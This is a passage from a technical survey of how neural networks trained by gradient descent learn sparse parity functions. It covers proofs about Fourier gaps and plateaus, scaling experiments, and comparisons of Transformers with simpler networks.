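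The number of steps grows in proportion to n in the main statement and to n² in the version that accompanies the proof. But the argument needs the large batch only once, so a schedule that took one step on n^k examples and then trained the output weights on small batches would need about n^k examples in all.

With the constants in the proof, the condition on n requires more than 600,000 input bits even for k = 2. Barak and colleagues trained their networks on far shorter inputs, mostly of 10 to 50 bits, so their theorem supports the mechanism and the scaling with n but does not apply to those networks.

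### Sign updates and fewer examples

In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) reduce the number of examples to about n^(k−1) by changing the network and the update. They replace the ReLU with the activation z^k, fix each output weight at +1 or −1, and use the loss 1 − y·f(x). The starting weights are again random signs.

For a neuron with output weight a, the population gradient moves a relevant weight w_j in the direction

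k!·a·(product of the neuron's other relevant weights),

and is exactly zero on every irrelevant weight. The activation's slope is a polynomial of degree k − 1, so it cannot correlate with a product of k + 1 bits. The same formula holds for odd k, because the slope always contains products of k − 1 bits.

Sign SGD replaces each gradient entry by its sign, and this version also replaces it by zero when its size is below 0.1·k!. With weight decay of 1 and learning rate η, each step changes a weight w to

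(1 − η)·w + η·s,

where s is −1, 0 or +1. What happens next depends on the neuron's starting signs:

- If a equals the product of the relevant starting signs, s matches the sign of each relevant weight, and those weights stay at exactly +1 or −1.
- If a has the opposite sign, the update works against each relevant weight, and those weights shrink towards zero.
- In both kinds of neuron, irrelevant weights have s = 0 and shrink by a factor of 1 − η at every step.

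After about (k + 1)·log n/η steps, everything except the relevant weights of the first kind of neuron is negligible. For n = 51, k = 4 and η = 0.1, that is roughly 200 steps. The width must be at least a constant times 5^k so that all 2^k sign patterns are about equally common among the surviving neurons.

The survivors then compute the parity. For k = 2 the four patterns contribute (x₁ + x₂)² twice with a positive sign and (x₁ − x₂)² twice with a negative sign, and the total is

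2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)² = 8·x₁x₂.

In general the sum over the 2^k patterns is k!·2^k times the parity.

The batch must be large enough for the thresholded signs to be correct. On one example, a gradient entry is typically of order n^((k−1)/2), because w·x is usually about √n in size and the slope raises it to the power k − 1. The average to be detected does not grow with n, so detecting it takes a batch larger than about n^(k−1). The number of steps is proportional to log n, so the total number of examples is still n^(k−1) times logarithmic factors. In the condition on the batch size, these factors have a combined power of k + 1, so for moderate n the guarantee requires a batch far larger than n^(k−1).

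Both changes have drawbacks. The sign of a gradient entry depends on the coordinate system, so the method relies on the relevant features being single input bits. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well on data in other coordinates. They also describe extending the analysis to ReLU or sigmoid activations as difficult. Their analysis does cover training the output weights as well, at a lower learning rate.

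### How n^(k−1) examples fit a bound of n^k

At first sight, a method that uses n^(k−1) examples appears to beat the n^k bound for statistical query learners. The two numbers count different things. One example contributes to the gradient of every weight, and a neuron has n input weights, so Kou and colleagues count n queries per neuron for each example. Their network has 2^Θ(k) neurons, a number exponential in k and independent of n, and the total is

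2^Θ(k) · n · n^(k−1) = 2^Θ(k) · n^k,

apart from logarithms.

The inequality of Edelman and colleagues gives the same answer, because its r is the number of parameters. In narrow networks r is proportional to n, so the remaining factor of n^(k−1) has to come from the examples and the steps. For the single neuron with n = 51 and k = 2, multiplying the 51 weights by the 331 examples gives about 17,000, which is more than the 1,275 possible sets. For k = 4 the product is about 44 million, compared with 249,900 possible sets.

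Sign SGD attains the exponent k, and no method subject to the inequality can improve on that exponent. Wide networks with sparse initialization can still use fewer examples.

### Guarantees for uniform bits

The case k = 2, the XOR problem, has stronger results, which Kou and colleagues compare with their own. Matus Telgarsky proved in 2022 that ordinary SGD learns it with about n² examples and a width of n². He also proved that about n examples are enough for a form of gradient flow, training in infinitesimally small steps, but only at a width of n^n. In 2023 Margalit Glasgow proved that ordinary SGD, training both layers of a ReLU network at once, needs only about n examples and a width that is a power of log n. For general k, Suzuki and co-authors (2023) also reached about n examples by adding noise to the updates, but their network's width and training time are exponential in n.

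The table leaves out logarithms, and the factors that depend on the target error.

| Result | k | Width | Examples | Changes to ordinary SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | even | about k·2^k | n^k in each batch | paired neurons with random-sign weights; the hidden layer takes one step |
| Kou and colleagues | up to about √n | exponential in k | n^(k−1) | activation z^k; thresholded sign updates; fixed output weights |
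| Suzuki and co-authors | any | e^n | n | added noise; about e^n steps |
| Telgarsky, SGD | 2 | n² | n² | none |
| Telgarsky, gradient flow | 2 | n^n | n | infinitesimal steps |
| Glasgow | 2 | power of log n | n | none |

For a test error of ε, Glasgow's theorem requires n to be at least exp((1/ε)^C) for some constant C. At ε = 0.1, this minimum would be about 22,000 if C were 1 and about 10^43 if C were 2.

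*Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) extends Glasgow's analysis to normally distributed inputs, where the label is the sign of −x₁x₂. It is not in the table because its input distribution is different. Some of its inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the two labels, which never happens with bits. About n examples still suffice, up to logarithms, and the neurons form four groups that point along the diagonals of the plane of x₁ and x₂. The guaranteed loss falls only like 1/√(log log n), but the network correctly classifies points at a fixed distance from the boundary with high probability.

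### Ordinary starting weights and small batches

For k above 2, the proofs for narrow networks on uniform bits rely on starting weights of +1 and −1. Standard software draws starting weights from a uniform or normal distribution, and Barak and colleagues found that training also succeeded with those. When the weights differ in size, the neuron's slope is a threshold function but not a majority vote, and no exact formula gives its Fourier coefficients. A proof would need a lower bound on the coefficients of order k − 1, and few such bounds exist.

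Numerical evidence suggests that the gap persists when the weights are random. For n = 15, Barak and colleagues computed the exact gradient by summing over all 32,768 inputs, with weights drawn from uniform and normal distributions. They used a weaker definition of the gap, the largest relevant entry minus the largest irrelevant one, which guarantees only that a learner can identify one relevant bit. A substantial share of random neurons had gaps comparable to majority's. Neurons with a sine activation, whose slope is not a threshold function, also had gaps of similar size.

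The theorem also does not cover small batches. It needs n^k examples before the hidden layer moves, while the same experiments succeeded even with one example per step. Many small steps can replace one large batch only while the weights stay near their starting values. In practice the weights drift as noise accumulates, and the majority formula does not apply to gradients computed at the new weights. This drift may help or hurt. Barak and colleagues suspect that it explains why their convergence times grew faster with n on larger problems, but they also found a case in which the gap widened during training.

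A 2023 paper by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz covers training on one example per step, which takes about n^(k−1) steps, but it assumes normally distributed inputs and trains the two layers separately. Kou and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend the argument to bits. For uniformly random bits, Barak and colleagues prove convergence at every batch size, but only for a simplified network that multiplies k linear functions, each of a separate block of the input.

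## A solved model in which error stays flat while the weights grow

Barak and colleagues' disjoint-PolyNet is a simplified network that can be solved by hand. Its relevant weights grow from the start of training, yet the error stays close to 50% for most of the run and then drops. The calculation involves no sampling noise, so random search cannot explain the plateau.

### The network and its gradient

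The network cuts the n input bits into k blocks of n' = n/k bits each and has one weight per bit. It computes the weighted sum of each block and multiplies the k sums together:

f(x) = (w₁·x⁽¹⁾) × (w₂·x⁽²⁾) × … × (w_k·x⁽ᵏ⁾),

where x⁽ⁱ⁾ contains the bits of block i and w_i their weights. The hidden set must contain exactly one bit from each block. For n = 400 and k = 4, that leaves 100 million possible sets, about a tenth of the 1.05 billion sets of four bits, so knowing the blocks shortens an exhaustive search only modestly. Physicists had already studied the same design with only the sign of the product as its output, under the name of tree parity machine.

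Multiplying out the k sums gives one term for each way of choosing one bit per block. Each term is a parity of k bits, multiplied by the weights of those bits. Parities are orthogonal, so only the term for the hidden set S correlates with the label y. If v_i is the weight on the relevant bit of block i, the average correlation loss, −y·f(x), is exactly

−v₁v₂…v_k.

The irrelevant weights do not appear in this expression, so the population gradient is zero on all of them. The proof for ReLU networks needed a Fourier gap to separate relevant from irrelevant weights, but here they are fully separated from the start. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights.

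Now let every weight start at 1 and let training follow gradient flow along the population gradient. The relevant weights stay equal, and their common value v obeys

v' = v^(k−1).

For k ≥ 3, the quantity 1/v^(k−2) falls at the constant rate k − 2, from 1 down to 0. The solution is therefore

v = (1 − (k − 2)t)^(−1/(k−2)),

which diverges at t = 1/(k − 2). When v has reached some value b, the share of the time still to come is 1/b^(k−2). For k = 4, v has only doubled after 75% of the time. For k = 2, v grows exponentially and never diverges.

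### Why the error waits for √n'

In each block, the weighted sum is v times the relevant bit plus the sum of the n' − 1 irrelevant bits, which acts as noise with a typical size of about √n'. The block's sum has the same sign as its relevant bit unless the noise points the other way and is larger than v. The network's answer is right when an even number of blocks have the wrong sign. Ignoring ties, this gives

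error = ½ − ½·q₁q₂…q_k,

where q_i is the probability that the noise in block i is smaller in size than v_i. Barak and colleagues approximate the noise by a normal distribution, which makes q_i the error function of v_i/(√2·|u_i|), where |u_i| is the length of the vector of irrelevant weights in that block. For n' = 100 and weights of 1, that length is √99, or about 9.95.

The table applies the formula to k = 4 and n' = 100.

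| v | share of time elapsed | a block's sum has the right sign | error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 54% | 0.500 |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 0.500 |
| 5 | 96% | 69% | 0.489 |
| 10 | 99% | 84% | 0.390 |
| 20 | 99.75% | 98% | 0.083 |
| 30 | 99.89% | 99.9% | 0.005 |

At v = 5, each block's sum already has the right sign 69% of the time, but the product of the four signs is right only 51% of the time. When v is small compared with √n', each q is about 0.8·v/√n', so the network's advantage over guessing is about ½(0.8·v/√n')^k. This advantage becomes noticeable only when v is a sizeable fraction of √n', and by then v is growing so fast that little time remains.

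The normal approximation smooths out steps in the exact error. When the irrelevant weights are exactly 1, the noise in a block of 100 is a sum of 99 signs, which is always odd, so the error changes only when v passes an odd integer. At v = 5 the exact error drops from 0.495 to 0.479, while the formula gives 0.489. At v = 10, between two steps, the two agree at 0.390. The error is exactly zero once v exceeds 99, the largest possible noise, which happens when 0.01% of the time remains.

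### The plateau theorem

Barak and colleagues prove that, for k ≥ 3, the share of training time left after the error falls below 49% is at most a constant times

n'^(1 − k/2).

The exponent follows from the two facts above, because the weights must reach a size proportional to √n', and the share of time left at that size is proportional to (√n')^−(k−2). For k = 4, the error formula gives a remaining share of 4.2% at n' = 100 and 0.042% at n' = 10,000. For k = 3, the plateau is much less pronounced, with remaining shares of 29% and 2.9% at the same values of n'.

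The result holds for any threshold below 50%, not just 49%, although a threshold closer to 50% needs a longer input before the flat part dominates. It also holds, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, when the starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution and the product of the relevant ones is positive.

The total time, 1/(k − 2), does not depend on n'. A longer input does not change how the weights grow and only moves the drop in error closer to the end. Gradient flow therefore explains the shape of the training curve but not a step count of n^k, which arises only when training has to estimate the gradient from examples.

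### Each weight waits for the others

Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others, so the squares of all k weights grow at the same rate, 2·v₁v₂…v_k, even when the weights start at different values. The differences between the squares therefore stay constant, which reduces the problem to one equation for any starting point. The table shows the solution for k = 4 when some relevant weights start at 0.1 and the rest at 1.

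| relevant weights starting at 0.1 | time until the weights diverge |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| one | 0.91 |
| two | 2.3 |
| three | 9.1 |
| all four | 50 |

One small weight slows training only slightly, because the three larger ones make it grow quickly. If all four weights are small, each grows at a rate of only 0.001 at first, and training takes 100 times as long as it does when they all start at 1.

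The same feedback occurs outside parity learning. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found it in linear networks, which have no activation function. When two weights are multiplied, their product follows an S-shaped curve, the difference of their squares stays constant, and the delay grows only logarithmically as the starting size shrinks. With three or more weights, the delay grows as a power of the inverse starting size. In the disjoint-PolyNet, starting all relevant weights at a gives a delay of a^−(k−2)/(k − 2).

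*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves this power law for the first plateau of deep networks with smooth activations. If the first r layers start at a small scale ε and r ≥ 3, the time to leave the plateau grows like 1/ε^(r−2), regardless of how many other layers the network has. Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant for each r from 1 to 6 at a single starting scale, and the law then closely predicted the times at the other scales. Their theorem assumes that the label correlates with the individual inputs, which is false for parities of two or more uniform bits. The theorem therefore supports the feedback mechanism but does not extend the parity result to deep networks.

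### Unfavourable starting signs

The plateau theorem assumes that the product of the relevant starting weights is positive, which holds half the time when their signs are random. If the weights start at +1 or −1 and the product is negative, gradient flow shrinks all the relevant weights towards zero, ever more slowly, and the error never falls below 50%.

The failure depends on the weights having exactly equal sizes. If one relevant weight is smaller in magnitude than the rest, it reaches zero first. The other weights are still nonzero at that point, so its gradient is too, and it passes through zero and changes sign. The product of the relevant weights is then positive and growth begins. For normally distributed starting weights, an unfavourable sign delays learning in gradient flow but does not prevent it.

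### The loss moves before the error does

The theorem concerns classification error. The correlation loss is not flat. For k = 4 and n' = 100, it falls from −1 at the start to −16 at v = 2 and −625 at v = 5. But the standard deviation of y·f(x) across examples is much larger, about 10,000 at the start and 15,400 at v = 5. At v = 2, an average over 10,000 test examples would have a random error of about 100, too large to detect an improvement of 15. At v = 5, the random error is about 150, so the drop of 624 in the loss is clearly visible, while the error rate is only about one percentage point below chance.

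The correlation loss has no minimum, so the weights grow without bound. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies a similar simplification of the loss near a saddle. In networks with more than two layers, the simplified flow also diverges in finite time, whereas real training usually slows down as it nears another saddle or a minimum. For linear networks, the growth equation in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) includes a factor that these simplified models lack. The factor is s − u, the difference between the target s and the current product of the weights u, so growth slows as u approaches s.

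In the disjoint-PolyNet, the square loss adds a term that shrinks every weight in a block by the same proportion. The error depends only on the ratio of the relevant weight to the irrelevant ones, and this ratio still grows at a relative rate of v^(k−2), as with the correlation loss. Because the added term keeps v smaller, the ratio grows more slowly and the error starts to fall later. The plateau thus doesn't require the correlation loss, although the explosive growth at the end does.

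### Training on batches of any size

Barak and colleagues also prove that SGD trains the disjoint-PolyNet with batches of any size, including a single example. Starting from weights of +1 or −1 with a positive product, and with learning rates that adapt to the weights, it reaches a small error with high probability within about

n'^(2k−1)

steps, up to logarithmic factors. For k = 4, n' = 100 and an error of 1%, the explicit bound is more than 10^20 steps, although there are only 10^8 candidate sets. The theorem shows that the cost is a power of n' with an exponent proportional to k, but its exponent is nearly twice the k of the statistical query bound.

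The exponent comes from how the proof bounds noise. Over T steps, the random errors in a weight add up to roughly √T times the size of one error, while the average gradient moves a relevant weight by an amount proportional to T. The proof uses a learning rate small enough to keep the accumulated noise in every weight below ½, even if the errors are as large as the largest possible gradient entry, which is of order n'^(k−1). The average gradient on a relevant weight is only about 1, so the relevant weights gain about √T/n'^(k−1), which reaches √n' when T is about n'^(2k−1).

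A typical gradient entry is only of order n'^((k−1)/2). With that value, the same estimate gives about n'^k steps, consistent with the lower bound, but this is a rough calculation, not a theorem. The proof also leaves out the acceleration, since it needs only a minimum rate of growth, so it shows that SGD succeeds but not that its error curve has a plateau.

Similar results exist for SGD on one example at a time in problems with a single hidden direction. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (2020) divides training into a search phase and a descent phase, and Barak and colleagues compare their plateau theorem to that work.

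In that 2020 analysis, the search phase lasts until the weights clearly correlate with the hidden direction, and its length depends on how hard the problem is. The descent phase then always takes a number of steps proportional to the input dimension d. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a newer class of updates, where obtaining the first weak correlation is the bottleneck and about d more steps, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a nearly correct answer.

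## Experiments on training time, input size and parity order

The proofs don't cover many common training practices, such as small batches, standard initial weights and a constant learning rate. Barak and colleagues trained networks under these conditions on parities with input sizes n of 10, 20 and 30 bits. Every network design in their main experiment learned them within 100,000 steps. Training time grew roughly like a power of n on the smallest problems and faster than that on larger ones.

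### Fifteen kinds of network

The main experiment covers fifteen configurations:

| Network | Configurations | Differences between them |
|---|---|---|
| two layers, ReLU activation | 3 | width 10, 100 or 1,000 |
| two layers, activation z^k | 3 | width 10, 100 or 1,000 |
| one neuron with an oscillating activation and a trainable output weight | 4 | shape of the activation |
| one neuron with an oscillating activation and a constant output weight | 4 | shape of the activation |
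| PolyNet | 1 | none |

A single neuron can compute a parity if its activation oscillates. If the neuron gives weight 1 to each relevant bit and 0 to the rest, its weighted sum is k when all relevant bits are +1 and drops by 2 for each one that is −1. The parity changes sign with each drop, so an activation that alternates between +1 and −1 at k, k − 2, k − 4 and so on gives the right answer. Barak and colleagues used four such activations: a zigzag with k straight pieces, a polynomial of degree k, an endless zigzag and a sine wave. The PolyNet multiplies k weighted sums, like the disjoint-PolyNet, but each of its sums runs over all n bits.

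They combined each configuration with k of 2, 3 and 4, eleven batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three loss functions and three distributions of starting weights. With the three values of n, that makes 13,365 combinations. For each one they ran 25 trials at each of four learning rates between 0.001 and 1. A trial converged if the network classified all 8,192 test examples correctly within 100,000 steps. All the combinations succeeded, meaning that at least five of the 25 trials (20%) converged for at least one learning rate.

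This criterion is lenient, since a combination passes even if 20 of its 25 trials fail at the best learning rate. Meeting it shows that a workable setting exists in each case. With larger batches, almost all trials converged in all fifteen configurations. Three other designs met the criterion only with batches of at least 16. Two were two-layer networks with k neurons, the smallest width that can represent the parity, and the third was a Transformer.

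Most configurations showed a long plateau followed by a rapid drop in error. Only the networks of width 100 and 1,000 with the activation z^k had an error that fell steadily from the start. Their error fell faster with greater width and larger batches, while ReLU networks kept their plateau at every batch size. Barak and colleagues have no explanation for this difference.

### Random search makes the wrong predictions

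If the noise in SGD moved the weights at random until they reached a solution, one would expect the error curve to stay flat and then drop suddenly. Barak and colleagues tested this explanation using only convergence times.

A learner that tests one random set of k bits per step is most likely to finish at the first step and less likely to finish at each step after that. Whatever the size of the problem, about 6.7% of its runs, or 67,000 in a million, finish within a tenth of the median time. Barak and colleagues trained networks a million times and found no runs that finished far ahead of the median, although some took much longer.

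They also trained several networks from the same starting weights on different random batches. These networks converged at similar times, while networks with different starting weights converged at widely different times. If noise in the batches drove a random search, networks with the same starting weights would also converge at different times. A learner that worked through a list of sets in an order determined by its starting weights would produce the same pattern, but 5% of its runs would finish within a tenth of the median time.

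The growth of the training time is also evidence against the idea that training is a random walk through weight space. The probability that random starting weights are close to a solution falls exponentially in n, so such a walk should take exponentially long for any k. On small problems the networks took about n^(αk) steps, where α is a small constant that depends on the architecture, although nothing in their design favours sparse functions. This argument does not rule out a search over sets of k bits, whose running time also grows like n^k.

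On larger problems, however, the networks' training times grow differently from the time of a search over sets, which is proportional to the number of sets, (n choose k). For k = 4, the search time grows like n^4.8 around n = 10 and like n^4.2 around n = 40, so its exponent falls towards k as n increases, whereas the measured exponents rise. Adding neurons also doesn't shorten training in proportion, as it would if each neuron ran its own search.

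### Why the fitted exponents do not extrapolate

The scaling n^(αk) comes from two sets of measurements. For all the configurations, Barak and colleagues took the convergence time of the fastest tenth of the trials at n = 10, 20 and 30, and found the smallest α for which it stayed below

c·(n − 9)^α,

with c equal to the time at n = 10. Subtracting 9 makes α much smaller than an ordinary exponent. A time that grew exactly like n³ would give α = 1.08. With three input lengths, the fit is an order-of-magnitude upper bound and says little about the shape of the curve.

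The second set of experiments is more informative. For selected configurations, it measured the median convergence time over 1,000 trials for n from 10 to 40 and k from 2 to 8, with a wider range of n for some small k. On small problems the medians follow a power law, which is a straight line on log-log axes. For larger n the line bends upwards. Some curves stop early because more than half of the trials on the hardest problems failed to converge within 100,000 steps, leaving no median to plot.

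A bend in the curve makes extrapolation unreliable. If training time grows like n³ up to n = 40 and like n⁴ beyond that, a line fitted to the first part underestimates the time at n = 1,000 by a factor of 25. The data don't show whether the exponent eventually settles.

However, the bend may come from the training recipe rather than the parity problem. These runs used batches of 32, and each configuration kept the same learning rate for every n. If weight drift during training is the cause, as Barak and colleagues suspect, larger batches or smaller learning rates at large n might restore the original exponent, but they did not test this.

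Other experiments also show that step counts depend on the training setup. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on a (20, 6)-parity. When they computed each gradient over all 1,048,576 possible inputs, which eliminates sampling noise, training took more than 2,000 steps. When they reused a fixed random sample of 16,384 inputs, it took only 1,500 steps and about a hundredth of the computation. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to chance imbalances in the small sample, which make the output weights grow faster and thereby speed up learning in the hidden layer. Training on a small sample with random labels gave a similar speed-up, and adjusting the starting scale or learning rate of individual layers removed much of the difference.

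The same experiments are far from the setting of the theorem in which one large step reveals the hidden bits. That step needs a learning rate of order n^k, which is 64 million here. Liu and colleagues consider this infeasible because of limited numerical precision and the behaviour of the second layer. Increasing the learning rate also did not consistently speed up training.

The problems are also too small to show how close the networks come to the theoretical minimum. The largest problem in the main experiment, with n = 30 and k = 4, has 27,405 candidate sets. A ReLU network of width 10 has 320 parameters, so after 86 steps it has computed more derivatives than there are sets, and the lower bound for gradient descent excludes almost nothing at this size. At n = 10 there are only 1,024 possible inputs, and a network with batches of 32 processes that many examples in 32 steps. The experiments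 support the claim that training time grows roughly like n^k over a narrow range, but they don't settle how it grows asymptotically. The recipe could need more computation than this trend suggests, and a better recipe could need less.

Later experiments on longer inputs have mostly reduced k to compensate. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tests two-layer ReLU networks on parities with (n, k) equal to (400, 2), (100, 3) and (50, 4), which have 79,800, 161,700 and 230,300 candidate sets. The (400, 2) problem has ten times the input length of (40, 3) but only about eight times as many candidate sets. The paper uses only one n for each k, so its runs cannot be used to estimate the exponent of n in the training time.

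Extrapolating in k is also risky. For n = 50, there are as many sets of 47 bits as of 3, and only 50 sets of 49 bits. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that SGD on a two-layer ReLU network with random-sign starting weights perfectly learns parities of almost all the bits. Gradient descent with limited precision and the correlation loss provably fails on such parities when the starting weights are normally distributed. Training succeeded with both kinds of starting weights in the small, sparse problems of Barak and colleagues.

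### Training with wrong labels

Barak and colleagues also trained a ReLU network of width 100 on (50, 3)-parities with randomly flipped labels, using five random seeds for each setting. The networks learned the relevant bits even when each label was flipped with probability 0.49, as measured by their accuracy on clean labels. They cannot have been doing a hidden form of Gaussian elimination, because at this noise level 50 randomly drawn examples all have correct labels only about once in 4 × 10^14 draws.

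Training took much longer with small batches and high noise. Some of that delay is unavoidable, because even exhaustive search would need about 138,000 examples at p = 0.49, by the same estimate that gave 62 at p = 0.1. With the constant learning rate of 0.1, some networks never settled at 100% accuracy. Barak and colleagues show training curves for one problem size and do not fit a formula to the training times, so they do not check whether the number of examples grows like 1/(1 − 2p)², as the theory predicts.

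### Layers that can only learn together

One way to train a deep network is to train its first layer alone, freeze it, and then train the next layer on its output. Barak and colleagues describe a case in which this approach fails at the first layer, although training all layers together works.

Their networks use the activation z². Each layer with this activation doubles the number of bits the network can multiply together, so a network with L layers, including a linear output layer, can represent parities of up to 2^(L−1) bits. For example, a three-layer network can compute the parity of four bits by computing the parities of two pairs and then combining them.

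Suppose someone trains only the first layer on a parity of four bits. A neuron's output is the square of a weighted sum, so its derivative with respect to a weight contains products of at most two bits. These products are uncorrelated with a product of four bits, so the population gradient is exactly zero for every weight and a batch gradient is only noise.

When all three layers train together, the derivative gains a third factor, the rate at which the final output responds to that neuron. This factor contains products of up to two bits, so the whole derivative can contain products of four bits and correlate with the label.

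The experiments confirmed that three-layer networks with only two neurons in the first layer and one in the second can learn all parities with k from 1 to 4 and n = 10, 20 and 30. They did so in all 10 trials and within 20,000 steps. Four-layer networks learned parities of up to six bits within 50,000 steps, and seven-bit parities within 500,000. Networks failed when k was too large for them to represent the parity.

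Barak and colleagues present this as a counterexample to a principle Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proposed in 2019, that deep networks succeed only where shallow ones already make some progress. The counterexample depends on an activation too weak for one layer to detect the parity. The proofs with the majority function show that the first layer alone can have a useful gradient with ReLU neurons, so the example does not imply that layer-by-layer training usually fails on parities.

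### Transformers against simpler networks

A Transformer reads its input as a sequence, here with one element per bit, and its attention heads set how much each position contributes to the result. Barak and colleagues tested a Transformer with a single block and 128 heads. Ordinary SGD succeeded in training it on only a few small problems, so they switched to Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) trains the same Transformer on a (40, 3)-parity with AdamW, a variant of Adam, but trains a ReLU network of width 1,000 with SGD. Any difference between the two networks in such experiments may therefore come from the optimizer rather than the architecture.

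The way a Transformer combines its heads also affects training. In *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025), a Transformer that multiplies the outputs of its three heads quickly learned 3-bit parities with n = 40 and n = 100. A version with six heads and a trainable output network converged only at the largest of three embedding sizes (the number of values used to represent each input bit). A product of three outputs already has the form of a 3-bit parity, so the faster network had part of the answer built in.

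*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reports the most extensive comparison, with more than 50,000 trained networks. It compares Transformers with multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks), all trained with Adam or AdamW. The parities are not sparse, since k is about half of n, so the number of candidate sets grows exponentially with n. The results therefore show how the architectures respond to difficulty, but give little evidence of how training time grows with n at a constant k.

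With 10,000 steps and batches of 256, the perceptrons improved steadily with more data. They reliably learned parities of 16 bits from 8,000 examples and of 22 bits from 80,000. The Transformers also learned 16 bits from 8,000 examples, but got worse with more examples. The Transformers failed at 12 bits or more when every batch was newly sampled.

Paren then let the number of steps grow in proportion to the number of examples. The table shows the Transformers' accuracy on 18-bit parities.

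| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, scaled steps | Test accuracy, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 0.993 | 0.537 | 0.817 | 0.494 |
| 8,000 | 0.889 | 0.757 | 0.867 | 0.705 |
| 24,000 | 0.594 | 0.549 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| 80,000 | 0.506 | 0.501 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With 80,000 examples, the Transformers could not fit even the training data in 10,000 steps, so they failed because they learned too slowly. With 100,000 steps, they learned the parity perfectly. The two schedules are identical at 8,000 examples, so the difference between 0.757 and 0.705 in that row roughly indicates how much the results vary between sets of runs.

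Paren attributes the slowdown to the data's greater diversity, and suggests that the useful part of the gradient becomes harder to detect as diversity grows. This cannot fully explain the results for short inputs, because there are only 4,096 strings of 12 bits and a random sample of 8,000 already contains about 86% of them. A run on fresh batches sees each string about 625 times. Both kinds of run therefore repeat strings many times, yet 8,000 examples gave the best results at every length and fresh batches failed. The chance imbalances that Liu and colleagues describe are a possible cause, since a fixed sample keeps them throughout training and fresh batches average them out.

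The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptrons, a different learning rate and additional regularization, so it is hard to attribute the differences in results to architecture alone. The extra parameters did not help the Transformers with longer parities. A perceptron with about 2,000 parameters learned parities of up to 18 bits from fresh examples, while a Transformer with about 40,000 struggled with 8 bits. Han and Ghoshdastidar gave a theoretical argument in 2025 that a single attention head can find the relevant bits where a perceptron of similar size cannot. Paren found the perceptrons more efficient in both parameters and computation, at least at these sizes.

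Paren varied the share of wrong labels from 0 to 40%. Perceptrons often memorized the noisy training set, while Transformers were more likely to learn the parity, particularly with more data. However, the Transformers' accuracy dropped more sharply than the perceptrons' as the parities became longer.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, found a similar advantage over LSTMs, recurrent networks that read the input one element at a time. They flipped bits of the input and left the labels alone. For a parity this has the same effect as label noise, because a flipped relevant bit reverses the parity and a flipped irrelevant bit changes nothing. If each bit flips with probability q, the label disagrees with the noisy input with probability

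½ − ½(1 − 2q)^k,

which is about 30% for q = 0.1 and k = 4. On (20, 4)-parities, with 300 runs per network type and noise level, both kinds of network failed in a large share of the noisy runs, but the Transformers succeeded more often, although the two did about equally well without noise.

This advantage does not extend to all functions of a few bits. Peters and colleagues point out that the parity is also the best predictor from noisy inputs, so a network that minimizes its error on the noisy data learns the parity. For most random functions of k bits, however, the best predictor from noisy inputs is simpler than the true function. In those cases, the Transformers typically reached near-optimal accuracy on the noisy data but failed to learn the function that produced the labels.

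## Measurements of hidden progress inside the network

Convergence times are evidence against random search, but they give little information about what changes during the plateau. To find out, Barak and colleagues recorded the weights and gradients of small networks trained on parities with known hidden sets.

### What counts as a progress measure

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the training algorithm's current state that helps predict how many steps remain until convergence. For plain SGD, the state consists of the weights. For Adam, it also includes the running averages of past gradients.

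Every algorithm has a progress measure unless it is memoryless, meaning that its expected remaining time never changes. A learner that tests a random set of three bits out of 50 at each step is memoryless. It needs 19,600 steps on average at the start, and after 15,000 failures it still needs another 19,600 on average.

If a learner instead tries the same sets in a fixed order, at most 4,600 remain after 15,000 failures, so its step count is a progress measure even though it has only eliminated wrong answers. Barak and colleagues give this example to show that trivial progress measures exist. Finding a progress measure in a neural network therefore rules out memoryless search but does not identify the mechanism. The case for a Fourier gap depends on the gradient calculations.

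### Weights on the relevant bits

The most direct measure is the size of the weights on the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues plotted all the weights of a single sine neuron and of a two-layer network of width 10 during training. The relevant weights grew gradually during the loss plateau, and the loss began to fall only once they were larger than all the irrelevant ones. Neurons in the same layer tended to learn the relevant bits at different times, which fits the staircase shape of some training curves.

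In the disjoint-PolyNet under gradient flow with all weights starting at 1, this measure exactly predicts how much of the training time remains, because the size of a relevant weight determines it. There is no formula for this prediction in the sine neuron or the ReLU network, where the plots show only that the measure grows before the loss drops.

### The largest weight change

Barak and colleagues also tracked a single number, the largest change in any weight since initialization:

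ρ = the maximum over i of |w_i(t) − w_i(0)|.

This measure relies on the same comparison as the convergence proof for the disjoint-PolyNet. While the weights stay close to their starting values, a relevant weight's drift along the average gradient grows in proportion to the number of steps t, but the accumulated sampling noise grows only like √t.

For the ReLU neuron with equal starting weights, n = 51 and k = 4, the average gradient on a relevant bit is about 0.00114. A batch of 32 examples gives an estimate with a random error of about 0.125, more than 100 times as large. The table shows how the gradient and the error accumulate, in units of the learning rate.

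| Steps | Drift of a relevant weight | Typical noise in any weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 12.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,140 | 125 |

The largest of 51 noisy weights typically moves about 2.5 times as far as an average one, so the drift exceeds the noise in all of them after roughly 75,000 steps. This calculation assumes a learning rate so small that the weights barely move in that time, which is rarely true in practice.

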